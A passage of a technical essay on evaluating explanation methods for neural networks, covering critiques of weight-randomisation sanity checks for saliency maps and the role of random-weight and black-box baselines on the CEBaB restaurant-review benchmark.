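Of the methods in the study that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT did not converge. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others, which is good evidence that the loss of negative values causes the convergence.

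A small convolutional filter connects only nearby positions, so convergence can be complete at each position before it has spread across the image. The later layers can then still brighten or dim whole regions, but they cannot bring out different details within them. Some users of LRP apply the basic rule in the top layers and a positive-weighted rule below. On VGG-16, this combination makes the maps respond to randomisation, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions.

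In an experiment meant to challenge the convergence account, Zheng and colleagues set most of the top layers' weights to zero instead of randomising them. The maps lost much of their content, which Zheng and colleagues argue would not have happened if the later layers had no influence. But deleting nearly all of a layer's connections can cut off the relevance to whole regions, which is consistent with local convergence. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the randomisation test. Random weights still point in all directions and pass the signal on, so a map can withstand randomisation but change under a different kind of damage.

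### What the architecture contributes

Some of the structure in a map comes from convolution itself. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network in which one 3-by-3 filter w slides over a grey image, a ReLU follows, and the output l(x) is the sum of all the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is:

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ

Here k and m run over −1, 0 and 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform region, either all nine are active or none are, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units is different, which changes the gradient.

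For example, a one-dimensional filter might have the weights (1, −3, 1). On the pixels 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, its response is negative everywhere except at the fourth pixel, where it is 1 − 3 + 5 = 3. The gradient is 0, 0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0, 0, which marks only the edge even though the filter is untrained.

This analysis explains less about deep networks than it may seem to. Summing gives every unit the same positive weight in the output, so no backward signals cancel. In Nie and colleagues' network, the output weights have random signs and the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" a similar principle holds for stacked layers. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, had conjectured more broadly that low-level features dominate explanations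 and that the architecture largely shapes those features.

There is much better evidence that random networks carry usable information about their inputs. The usual test is to train only a final classifier, or read-out, on top of random weights. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) did this with networks that apply filters and then pool the squared responses of neighbouring positions. On greyscale versions of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the best random network reached 53.2% accuracy, the best trained one 59.5%, and a linear classifier on the raw pixels 28.2%. Most of the improvement over raw pixels therefore required no training of the filters.

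Saxe and colleagues also proved that, for any filter, the input that most strongly activates such a pooling unit is close to a wave pattern at the filter's strongest frequency, and that the pattern's exact position hardly matters. A pooling unit with a random filter therefore still detects a particular texture and tolerates small shifts, which is useful for recognising objects. Convolution is only part of the explanation, because networks with a different random filter at every position scored just 1.5 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 on average and still beat raw pixels.

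Similar results exist for other data. With handwritten digits, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that a read-out's error fell from 8% to 2% when it used the random features of an untrained convolutional network. For sound, the survey *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that random convolutional features beat some hand-designed ones but do much worse than trained ones.

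In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) report the result closest to saliency maps. They added up the last feature maps of a ResNet-50, kept the positions with above-average totals, and drew a box around them. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of their combined area. On ImageNet, 51.9% of the boxes were correct with trained weights and 48.2% with random weights.

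Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLUs tend to switch them off. Replacing the ReLUs with sigmoid or arctan functions did reduce accuracy. But softplus, a smooth function that never switches off completely, did at least as well as ReLU, so the explanation is probably incomplete. The effect also depends on the design. Using random instead of trained weights lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 40.5% for a vision transformer, and from 52.9% to 33.8% for ResNet-50 with CAM, a forerunner of GradCAM that uses the weights of the final classification layer.

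*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) gives a more striking but less direct demonstration. It restores damaged images with a convolutional network that has never seen another image. The method feeds a fixed random vector into a randomly initialised network and adjusts the weights until the output, once degraded in the same way, matches the damaged picture. The output before degradation is the restored image. For enlarging low-resolution images, the survey *Deep Learning for Image Super-resolution* (2019) puts this method about 1 decibel above bicubic interpolation, a standard formula for enlarging images, and about 2 decibels below networks trained on many examples. The result shows that the architecture favours natural-looking images over noise, since the network has no other source of knowledge about what images look like. It is not evidence about untrained networks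 as such, because the weights do not stay random.

A randomly initialised network serves as a baseline that removes the effects of learning but keeps those of the input and the architecture. A map that looks the same for a trained and a random network may therefore still carry information about where the edges or the object are. Adebayo and colleagues, however, would use such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

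## Does failing the weight-randomisation test condemn a saliency method?

The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues presents the weight-randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 study fully passed its checks. Together, these claims would rule out most saliency methods. Several researchers agree that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but object that two maps can look or score alike for other reasons.

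### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, raised the earliest objection in *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop paper in which Adebayo and colleagues first reported their results. They repeated cascading randomisation for Integrated Gradients on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits.

The workshop paper had dropped the signs of the maps before computing rank correlations, and it had counted every pixel, including the background. With an all-black blank input, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel zero whatever the weights are, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros tie for last place in both rankings, which is enough to produce a high correlation. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation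 in a large image is:

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives a rank correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern by simulation. Almost any pair of networks would have produced the correlation of nearly 1 reported in the workshop paper.

They then averaged over 50 images, leaving out the black pixels. The unsigned correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. It stayed there because a map made from random gradients is still the image multiplied by a random vector, and two such products for the same image have an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

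The maps also changed visibly as the network became random when Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative pixels in separate colour channels. Parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative, and maps that had marked whole strokes became disjointed. The values in an Integrated Gradients map add up to the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for the blank input. This sum shrank towards zero as more layers became random, but an ordinary heat map hides the change because the software stretches every map to the same range.

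The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports both signed and absolute correlations and, according to a note on the workshop paper, addresses Sundararajan and Taly's concerns. A defender of the test can also point out that many people view saliency maps without signs, and that the outline of the object survives randomisation in those maps. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people use the pictures rather than the numbers. They claim only that the workshop paper had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy. Their objection succeeds for signed maps, but maps that show only magnitudes still have the problem that Adebayo and colleagues described.

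### Two models that respond to the same object

Only the digit varies between MNIST images, so a trained network has to use it, and a random network's output also varies with it. Correct saliency maps for the two networks could therefore look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ImageNet may have a similar problem, since many of its photographs show one centred object that matches the label.

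They treat this as confounding, which occurs when a common cause makes two things vary together. Here the common cause is the task. It determines what the trained model learns and also which images the researcher uses to test the maps. The standard remedy is to make the comparison separately for each task and then average:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

E(x; Mₜ) is the map for image x from a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and the last factor is the probability that x belongs to task t. The 2018 test is the special case in which the sum covers only natural tasks, such as recognising digits.

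Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network should use a feature that a random one would not single out. In the simplest task, they took half the MNIST images, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test in 2018, gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on ordinary digits.

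For another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape, if any, and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso beside a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair came from the five classes that determined the label. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy, and in the published examples both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph. With a random ResNet-18, or a pretrained one without fine-tuning, the maps covered both photographs.

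These results show that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but they are example pictures without similarity scores and do not show which layers the maps depend on. The networks in each comparison could differ in their early layers as well as their late ones. Nie and colleagues had already found that the early layers affect Guided Backpropagation, while Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer does not affect it. The results on the new tasks are compatible with both findings.

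Under the averaged formula, a method can pass because its maps change on one specially designed task. In practice, this is little help to someone with an ordinary image classifier, where the maps of a trained and a random network may still look the same. Yona and Greenfeld found no reason in these tests to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation, and they suspect that the condition is too weak to separate existing methods.

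### Images and text

The kind of data matters too. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared an Inception image network with BERT, a text transformer they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without its input multiplier.

On images, the maps without the multiplier looked random by the third step of cascading randomisation, while those with the multiplier kept the object's structure. The SSIM score was about half as high without the multiplier. On text, the median cosine similarity between explanations before and after randomisation was close to zero for both versions. This is because BERT represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, and the method adds the importance values along this list to get a single score. Positive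 and negative values can cancel in the sum, and the list, unlike an image, has no visible outline that could survive randomisation.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency methods are more sensitive to randomisation on text than on images, but the comparison is less clear because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The rank correlations they computed were close to zero for both, with and without the multiplier. The difference between images and text therefore depends mainly on SSIM and on how the pictures look, which fits Sundararajan and Taly's account.

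Other measurements by Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that some of the change in a map may be numerical error. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the change in the output when the input changes a little. For Integrated Gradients with the multiplier, average infidelity on the Inception network rose from 2.8 before randomisation to more than 12 million partway through. The score depends on the scale of the outputs, so the jump's size is hard to interpret. But the researchers think random weights made the network's function less smooth, which made the finite sum used to approximate the integral less accurate. On BERT, infidelity stayed close to zero throughout.

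### When the rankings disagree

The objections so far concern particular methods or datasets. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that the test cannot rank methods. They start from a conflict between the test and another kind of evaluation.

An occlusion test hides the parts of an image that a map marks as most important and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Binder and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 ImageNet images with three trained networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). They replaced the 30 small regions with the highest average importance, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the image. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But the gradient-based methods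 did better on the randomisation test with SSIM as the measure.

A disagreement between two tests does not show which one is wrong. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occluded images are unnatural and that other ways of hiding a region would give other results. Blurring may also favour some methods, since it removes fine detail and leaves smooth areas almost unchanged. A map that marks edges and texture would have an advantage even if it did not depend on the model, and the comparison did not include an edge detector to measure that advantage. Their case is stronger because they also identify two faults in the randomisation test itself.

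#### The reward for noise

For one patch of two maps A and B, SSIM is:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The μ's are the means of the patch in each map, the σ²'s are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the absolute value of the score is lowest when σ_AB is zero. Two maps of independent random noise meet this condition, so they would do very well on a test that rewards low similarity. The supplement to Binder and colleagues' 2022 preprint proves similar results for rank correlation and a normalised squared error.

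Gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage in the test. When the score falls after randomisation, a researcher cannot tell how much of the fall comes from the new weights and how much from the noisiness of the maps.

The gradient is an exact property of the network, so gradient maps do depend on the weights, and their noisy appearance is not an error in the method. But a change in the weights that made little difference to the prediction could change the map completely. A large change in the map is therefore poor evidence that the map is a good explanation.

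#### What a partly random network still computes

The other fault concerns networks in which only the top layers are random. Binder and colleagues write such a network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, for example one in a patch of smooth lake surface, then f cannot respond to it either, whatever weights g has. A faithful map must give that pixel little importance both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should partly agree.

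To illustrate this, the study used a trained VGG-16, leaving everything up to layer 12 unchanged and randomising the rest with five different seeds. It computed LRP maps for three photographs, whose correct labels were tench (a fish), golf ball and church. After randomisation, the maps still showed the outline of the fish, the fingers holding it, the flagstick and the ball, while the lake, skin and grass stayed unimportant. Maps of the activations at layer 12, computed without the random layers, showed similar patterns. The evidence is visual, as the study gives no similarity scores for this experiment.

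Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives a strong group of inputs, each at least K times as large as any input in a weak group. Let γ be the square root of the number of weak inputs divided by the number of strong ones. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than:

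P = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K/γ)

This is about 6% with groups of equal size and K = 5, and about 12% if the weak group is four times as large. The new weights change the neuron's output a lot, but the same inputs usually dominate it. The theorem covers a single neuron, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on example maps.

Skip connections preserve even more, because they copy activations past a group of layers and add them back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed, which fairly reflected the effect on the network, so a method could only have scored better on the test by being less faithful.

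The argument about φ relies on trained lower layers, so it does not apply once every layer is random. It cannot explain why some LRP maps for a fully random vision transformer still resembled the originals.

### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

The same research community has tried to repair the weight-randomisation test, also called the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). *Sanity Checks Revisited*, a workshop paper by Hedström et al. (2023), proposed two new versions, which Hedström and colleagues examined at greater length in 2024.

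Smooth MPRT deals with noise by averaging maps before comparing them. If f is the trained network, f̂ the randomised one, gᵢ random noise added to the image and ρ a similarity measure such as SSIM, the score is:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ; f), (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ; f̂) )

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging over noisy copies raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods, so they looked less sensitive to the weights. The scores of Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule hardly changed. Using more than N = 50 copies makes little difference. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The direction fits Binder and colleagues' theory, but the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap. Hedström and colleagues also concede that noisiness may be a real property of a method,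 in which case removing it before the test could misrepresent what users will see.

Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure. It sorts the values in a map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. The score is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

q = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

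A random network's output carries less information, so the idea is that its explanation should be more disordered. This version of the test needs only two maps per image and avoids any dispute about the order in which to randomise the layers.

It also reversed one of the best-known findings of 2018, since Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best across all four combinations of network and dataset. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included maps of random numbers, which should rank last. These maps scored lower than under the original test, but in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below them.

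One reason to be cautious about the new ranking is that a histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. If a map with the values 0, 0, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 0, 0, the important pixels have moved to the other end, but the histogram's entropy is unchanged, so the score is zero. A method could therefore respond strongly to the weights and still score zero.

Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of all three versions on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results after a slight disturbance of the inputs or weights and different results after a severe one. In 16 comparisons, covering four sets of explanation methods on each of the four combinations, Efficient MPRT came first nine times, Smooth MPRT seven times and the original never. But the best score was only 0.74, and many of the differences were small. For one set of methods on VGG-16, the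 three versions scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650.

The supplement also compares the usual top-down order with randomisation from the input layer upwards, which Binder and colleagues had suggested as a possible improvement. In either order, the network's accuracy fell to chance as soon as the first layer was randomised. The maps changed more when randomisation started at the input layer, and Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺-rule looked much more sensitive than they did in the top-down order. Starting at the input layer removes trained features that would otherwise persist, but it can hide a weakness, because a method that depends only on the first layers would do well.

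### Is the model or the explainer at fault?

These objections share a difficulty that Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. It arises when an explanation scores badly and nobody can tell whether the explanation method or the model is responsible. In the randomisation test, a similar map may mean that the method ignores the weights, or that the randomised model still works much as before, in which case the method was right to give a similar map.

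In support, Akhavan Rahnama cites evidence that networks can memorise random labels and learn something useful from corrupted ones. That evidence is about training, so it is more relevant to the label-randomisation test than to a network with wholly random weights. The ResNet-34 experiment is a better example for partial randomisation. A fall in accuracy to chance does not show that the trained layers have stopped influencing the output, because their strong activations can still dominate it.

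Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explanation methods on models simple enough to have a known explanation. In logistic regression, the log-odds of a class are a constant plus one term wₘxₘ for each feature, and these terms can serve as the correct importance values. The test does not randomise the model's weights, so an error can be attributed to the explanation method. He acknowledges that success on a simple model does not guarantee success on a black box.

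For a linear model, gradient times input computes exactly wₘxₘ, so by this standard both eight-pixel maps in the earlier example were correct. Their absolute rank correlation was 0.94, even though the two models had unrelated weights. A method can therefore get a high similarity score even when it has explained both models perfectly.

### What a failure still shows

Despite these objections, a method that returns the same map whatever the weights are, as an edge detector does, is still unsuitable for any task that depends on what the model has learned. Few published saliency methods are this extreme. For every method that Hedström and colleagues tested, the maps changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so all of them pass if the test requires only some sensitivity to the weights.

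A saliency map that depends on the early layers but not the later ones is a poor guide to why the network chose one class over another, as Sixt and colleagues found, but it may still show which parts of the image the early layers respond to. Knowing which layers a map depends on is therefore more useful than knowing its average similarity score.

The scores do not justify ranking the remaining methods. The difference between a similarity of 0.3 for one method and 0.5 for another could come from noise, missing signs, shared black pixels, the choice of task or the order of the layers. Binder and colleagues would use the score only as a binary test of whether randomisation affects the explanation. To choose between two methods that both respond to the weights, a researcher needs other evidence, such as results on tasks like Yona and Greenfeld's, where the relevant part of the image is known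 in advance.

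## What happens when the black box is used as its own explainer?

Concept-based explanations can be checked more directly than saliency maps, since nobody knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary photograph. For example, a person can rewrite a restaurant review so that the service was good instead of bad, then run the model on both versions. An explanation of the role of service should predict the difference between the two outputs.

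On a benchmark of this kind, Wu and colleagues found that the random-weight explainer and the untouched black box both did far worse than their trained proxy model. But the two null baselines failed for different reasons, and on one of the three measures the random-weight explainer did better than every earlier explanation method.

### Measured effects in restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the benchmark, *CEBaB*, from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to edit the reviews. Each edit had to make one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and leave the rest unchanged. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects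 in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

Let N be the black-box model, which gives a probability for each of the five ratings. If x is a review and x̃ the same review after an edit, the effect of the edit is a list of five numbers:

e = N(x̃) − N(x)

The explanation method gets x and a description of the edit, such as "service becomes positive", but not the edited text. Its prediction ê is compared with e in three ways, and lower is better in each:

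L2 error = ‖e − ê‖

cosine distance = 1 − (e · ê) / (‖e‖ ‖ê‖)

norm difference = | ‖e‖ − ‖ê‖ |

Here ‖e‖ is the length of the vector e, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The norm difference depends only on their lengths, and the L2 error depends on both direction and length. The benchmark averages each error over many pairs of texts.

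Even a perfect explainer would have some error, because the measured effect depends on how the editor worded the change. One pair in the dataset is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The second text was supposed to leave the ambiance unmentioned, but the rating went from one star to five. No method could predict that from the description of the edit. Such cases seem uncommon, since most labellers agreed in 99% of the edits that the aspect had the intended value. In the 176 cases where one review was edited twice towards the same goal, the two results usually got ratings within one star of each other.

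Abraham and colleagues tested seven methods on the benchmark, and most could not beat the simplest, a baseline that finds another real review with the labels the edited review should have, runs the black box on it, and subtracts N(x). The S-Learner usually had the lowest L2 error. One model predicts the four aspect labels from the text, and a second, a logistic regression, predicts the black box's output from those labels. The S-Learner explains an edit by changing one label and taking the difference between the regression's two outputs.

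### How the proxy model learns to respond to a swap

The proxy model relies on interchange interventions, which copy part of a network's internal state from its run on one input to its run on another. Suppose review x complains about a rude waiter and review s, about a different restaurant, praises the staff. The researcher runs the network on s and saves some of its activations, then runs it on x, overwrites the same activations with the saved ones, and lets the network finish. If those activations carry the network's information about service, and nothing else, the output should be what it would have been for x with good service.

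Researchers first used interchange interventions to analyse existing networks. According to the Stanford AI Lab, an early form of the analysis helped explain how transformers generalise on inference problems involving negation. Wu and colleagues also use the interventions during training, to produce a network in which swapping internal states has the intended effect.

They start with a copy of the black box, P, and freeze the original. Each of the four concepts gets its own slice of activations. In BERT, the slices are 192 numbers wide and come from the first text position in the tenth of twelve layers. Four of them fill the 768 numbers at that position. A training step for service then goes as follows:

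1. Take a review x and its edited version x̃, in which the service is now positive.
2. Run the frozen black box on x̃ to get the target, N(x̃).
3. Pick a source review s with positive service. It may differ from x in every other respect.
4. Run P on s and save the service slice, Hₛ.
5. Run P on x with its service slice H replaced by Hₛ.
6. Adjust P's weights so that the output moves closer to N(x̃).

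The loss for this step is a cross-entropy, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L_swap = CE( N(x̃), P with H ← Hₛ on x )

P is not given the edited text, so the swapped slice is its only source of information about the change in service. To reduce the loss, P has to encode whatever matters about service in that slice. It also has to keep information about the food or the noise out of the slice, because s is an arbitrary review in other respects.

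Two other losses have a third of the weight each. One keeps P's ordinary predictions close to N's. The other trains a small probe to read the concept's label from its slice. Once training is over, no edited text is needed, and the explanation is:

ê = (P with H ← Hₛ on x) − N(x)

A simpler version of the proxy marks the edit by appending a special token to the review instead of swapping activations. It scores about as well, but it has no slice to swap, so the two nulls apply only to the hidden-state version.

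### The scores of the two nulls

The table compares the trained proxy with both nulls (a P with random weights, and N itself in place of P) for four black boxes. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are transformers, and the LSTM is an older design that reads text word by word. The last column gives the best score any earlier method reached on each measure, so its scores come from several methods.

| Black box | Error | Trained proxy | Random weights | Black box as proxy | Best earlier score |
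|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | L2 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | cosine | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| | norm difference | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | L2 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| | cosine | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| | norm difference | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | L2 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| | cosine | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | norm difference | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
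| LSTM | L2 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| | cosine | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| | norm difference | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

These figures are from the 2022 preprint of the paper, which Wu and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. They trained these proxies on 19,684 pairs of texts made from the human edits. The earlier methods had not used the edited reviews, so part of the proxy's lead could have come from the extra data. But when they gave the same data to the S-Learner, its L2 error on BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73.

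A further ablation shows that the swap loss matters much more than the probe loss. Removing only the swap loss raised the BERT proxy's L2 error from 0.45 to 0.79, about the same as for the nulls, while removing the probe loss raised it only to 0.47. Without the swap loss, training still taught a probe to read each concept from its slice, but swapping the slice did not have the right effect on the output.

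The preprint doesn't say whether the proxy was trained after its weights were randomly initialised, but the accuracy figures suggest that it wasn't. Wu and colleagues measure accuracy by macro-F1, which averages over the five ratings and has a maximum of 1. The random-weight proxies scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and a model that gives every review the same rating would score about 0.07 if that rating applied to a fifth of the reviews. The LSTM is the clearest case because its recurrent layers start from random weights in ordinary training too, yet the black-box LSTM scored 0.60 and the random-weight proxy only 0.13.

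If the random proxy was untrained, it lacks both the trained proxy's knowledge of the task and its training on swaps, so we cannot tell which of these caused its bad score. Using the black box as the proxy is more informative, since it has the knowledge of the task (macro-F1 of 0.70 on BERT) and lacks only the training on swaps.

### Why the black box predicts almost no effect

Training the black box to predict ratings didn't require it to store information about service in one particular set of 192 activations. That information could be spread over all 768 activations at that position, or over other positions in the text, so replacing the slice may change the output very little. If the output doesn't change at all, it is still N(x), and the explanation is N(x) − N(x), which is zero.

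We can work out how an explainer that always predicts no effect would score. With ê = 0:

L2 error = ‖e − 0‖ = ‖e‖

norm difference = | ‖e‖ − 0 | = ‖e‖

Both averages therefore equal the mean size of the true effects. Cosine distance is undefined for a vector of zeros, but tiny predictions in unrelated directions would have an average distance of about 1.

By the triangle inequality, the norm difference cannot exceed the L2 error. When the true effect is not zero, the two are equal only if the prediction is zero or points in exactly the right direction. On RoBERTa, the black box has an L2 error of 0.84 and a norm difference of 0.83, and its cosine distance of 0.93 shows that its predictions do not generally point in the right direction. Its predicted effects must therefore be close to zero for most reviews. This is an inference from the averages, because Wu and colleagues do not report the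 sizes of the predictions.

The fit is slightly looser for BERT (0.80 and 0.76) and clearly worse for GPT-2 (0.65 and 0.57) and the LSTM (0.73 and 0.59). Where the swap happens may explain this order. In RoBERTa it happens at layer 8 of 12, so four more layers can draw on text positions that the swap did not touch. BERT has two layers left after the swap. In GPT-2 the slice is in the last layer, and in the LSTM it is part of the final summary of the review, so the swapped numbers go almost directly to the classifier. Changing them is bound to affect the output, whether or not the slice has anything to do with service.

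To illustrate what the slices contain, Wu and colleagues also computed Integrated Gradients for one review, counting only the influence that passes through each concept's slice. The review complains of loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. In the untouched black box, all four slices had small positive scores for a good rating, from 0.03 to 0.26, despite the complaints about noise and ambiance. After training with the swap loss but no probe loss, the scores were −0.98 for noise, −0.24 for ambiance, 1.11 for food and 1.16 for service, which matches the review. This is only one review, and the full method did worse on it than this reduced version, giving food a score of −0.88 despite the praise for the pasta.

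The black-box baseline also has a weakness. Wu and colleagues tried several layers and slice widths for the trained proxy, chose the ones that scored best on the test set, and used them for their other results. The black box had to use the same slices. Swaps might have worked better along other directions in its activations. Searching for those directions would have made a stronger baseline, although a flexible enough search can find apparent concepts even in an untrained network. The result is good evidence that these slices of the black box do not isolate the concepts, but it doesn't show that the black box has no usable representation of service anywhere.

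### Why random weights get the direction half right

The random-weight proxy knows nothing about restaurants, yet its cosine distance is lower than the best earlier score on all four black boxes. On BERT it is 0.52, against 0.59. The reason is that the true effect and the explanation have a term in common:

e = N(x̃) − N(x)

ê = (proxy's output) − N(x)

Both subtract N(x), which the explainer gets for free by running the black box on the original review. An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose the black box is confident that a review has five stars, and an edit makes three stars the most likely rating:

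N(x) = (0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9)

N(x̃) = (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0)

Now take an explainer that ignores both the review and the edit, and always guesses a probability of 0.2 for each rating:

e = (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.9)

ê = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, −0.7)

The cosine distance between these vectors is about 0.09, which would be an excellent score. The guess correctly predicts the biggest change, the fall in the five-star probability, simply because it subtracts a number as large as 0.9.

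Subtracting N(x) does not always help. If the edit had made the black box slightly more confident, with N(x̃) = (0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.95), the same guess would have had a cosine distance of 1.72. But when an edit has a large effect, the black box has usually moved away from its original rating, and subtracting N(x) then helps. The random proxy's average of about 0.5 presumably includes both kinds of case.

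The shared term has no such influence on the L2 error, because it cancels:

‖e − ê‖ = ‖N(x̃) − (proxy's output)‖

The L2 error is the distance between the guessed output and the true output for the edited review. In the example, it is 0.51 for the constant guess and 1.10 for an explainer that predicts no effect.

The shared term doesn't help the black box when it is used as the proxy. If the swap has no effect, the black box outputs N(x), so the two terms cancel and leave no direction. This is why the black box has a much worse cosine distance on BERT (0.86) than the randomly initialised model (0.52), even though only the black box has learned to interpret restaurant reviews.

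Other results support this account. Abraham and colleagues had used a different random explainer, the difference between two random probability vectors, which does not include N(x). Wu and colleagues also tried an explainer that runs the black box on a randomly chosen review and subtracts N(x). In another ablation, they kept the trained proxy but picked the source review at random, regardless of its labels. The table compares these explainers on BERT.

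| Explainer | Subtracts N(x)? | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random probability vectors | no | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Black box on a random review | yes | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Proxy with random weights | yes | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Trained proxy, random source review | yes | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The last three have no information about the concept's new value, and their cosine distances are almost identical. On the other black boxes, too, they all fall between 0.51 and 0.57. The random-source figures are for proxies trained on matched pairs of real reviews instead of human edits. With the right source review, that BERT proxy had a cosine distance of 0.45. The explainer without the shared term has a cosine distance of 1.00 on all four black boxes.

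For any method that subtracts N(x), the chance level for cosine distance on this benchmark is therefore a little over 0.5. The trained BERT proxy's 0.36 is about a third better than that, but would seem almost two-thirds better if chance were 1.00. The ranking is unfair to the S-Learner, which takes both of its terms from its own regression. It scores 0.63 on BERT without using N(x), yet ranks below a network with random weights that does use it.

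Cosine distance can give a worse score to a baseline that uses better information. On all four black boxes, the baseline that looks up a review with the right labels had a worse cosine distance than the one that picks a review regardless of its labels (0.60 against 0.53 on BERT), although its norm difference was better. A matched review often gets a rating close to the original's, so the difference between the two outputs is probably small and its direction arbitrary.

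Wu and colleagues also used cosine distance on held-out reviews to decide when to stop training the proxy. They note that the other two errors were still falling when cosine distance reached its minimum, so the trained proxy might have done better on those with a different stopping rule.

### How bad is a catastrophic failure?

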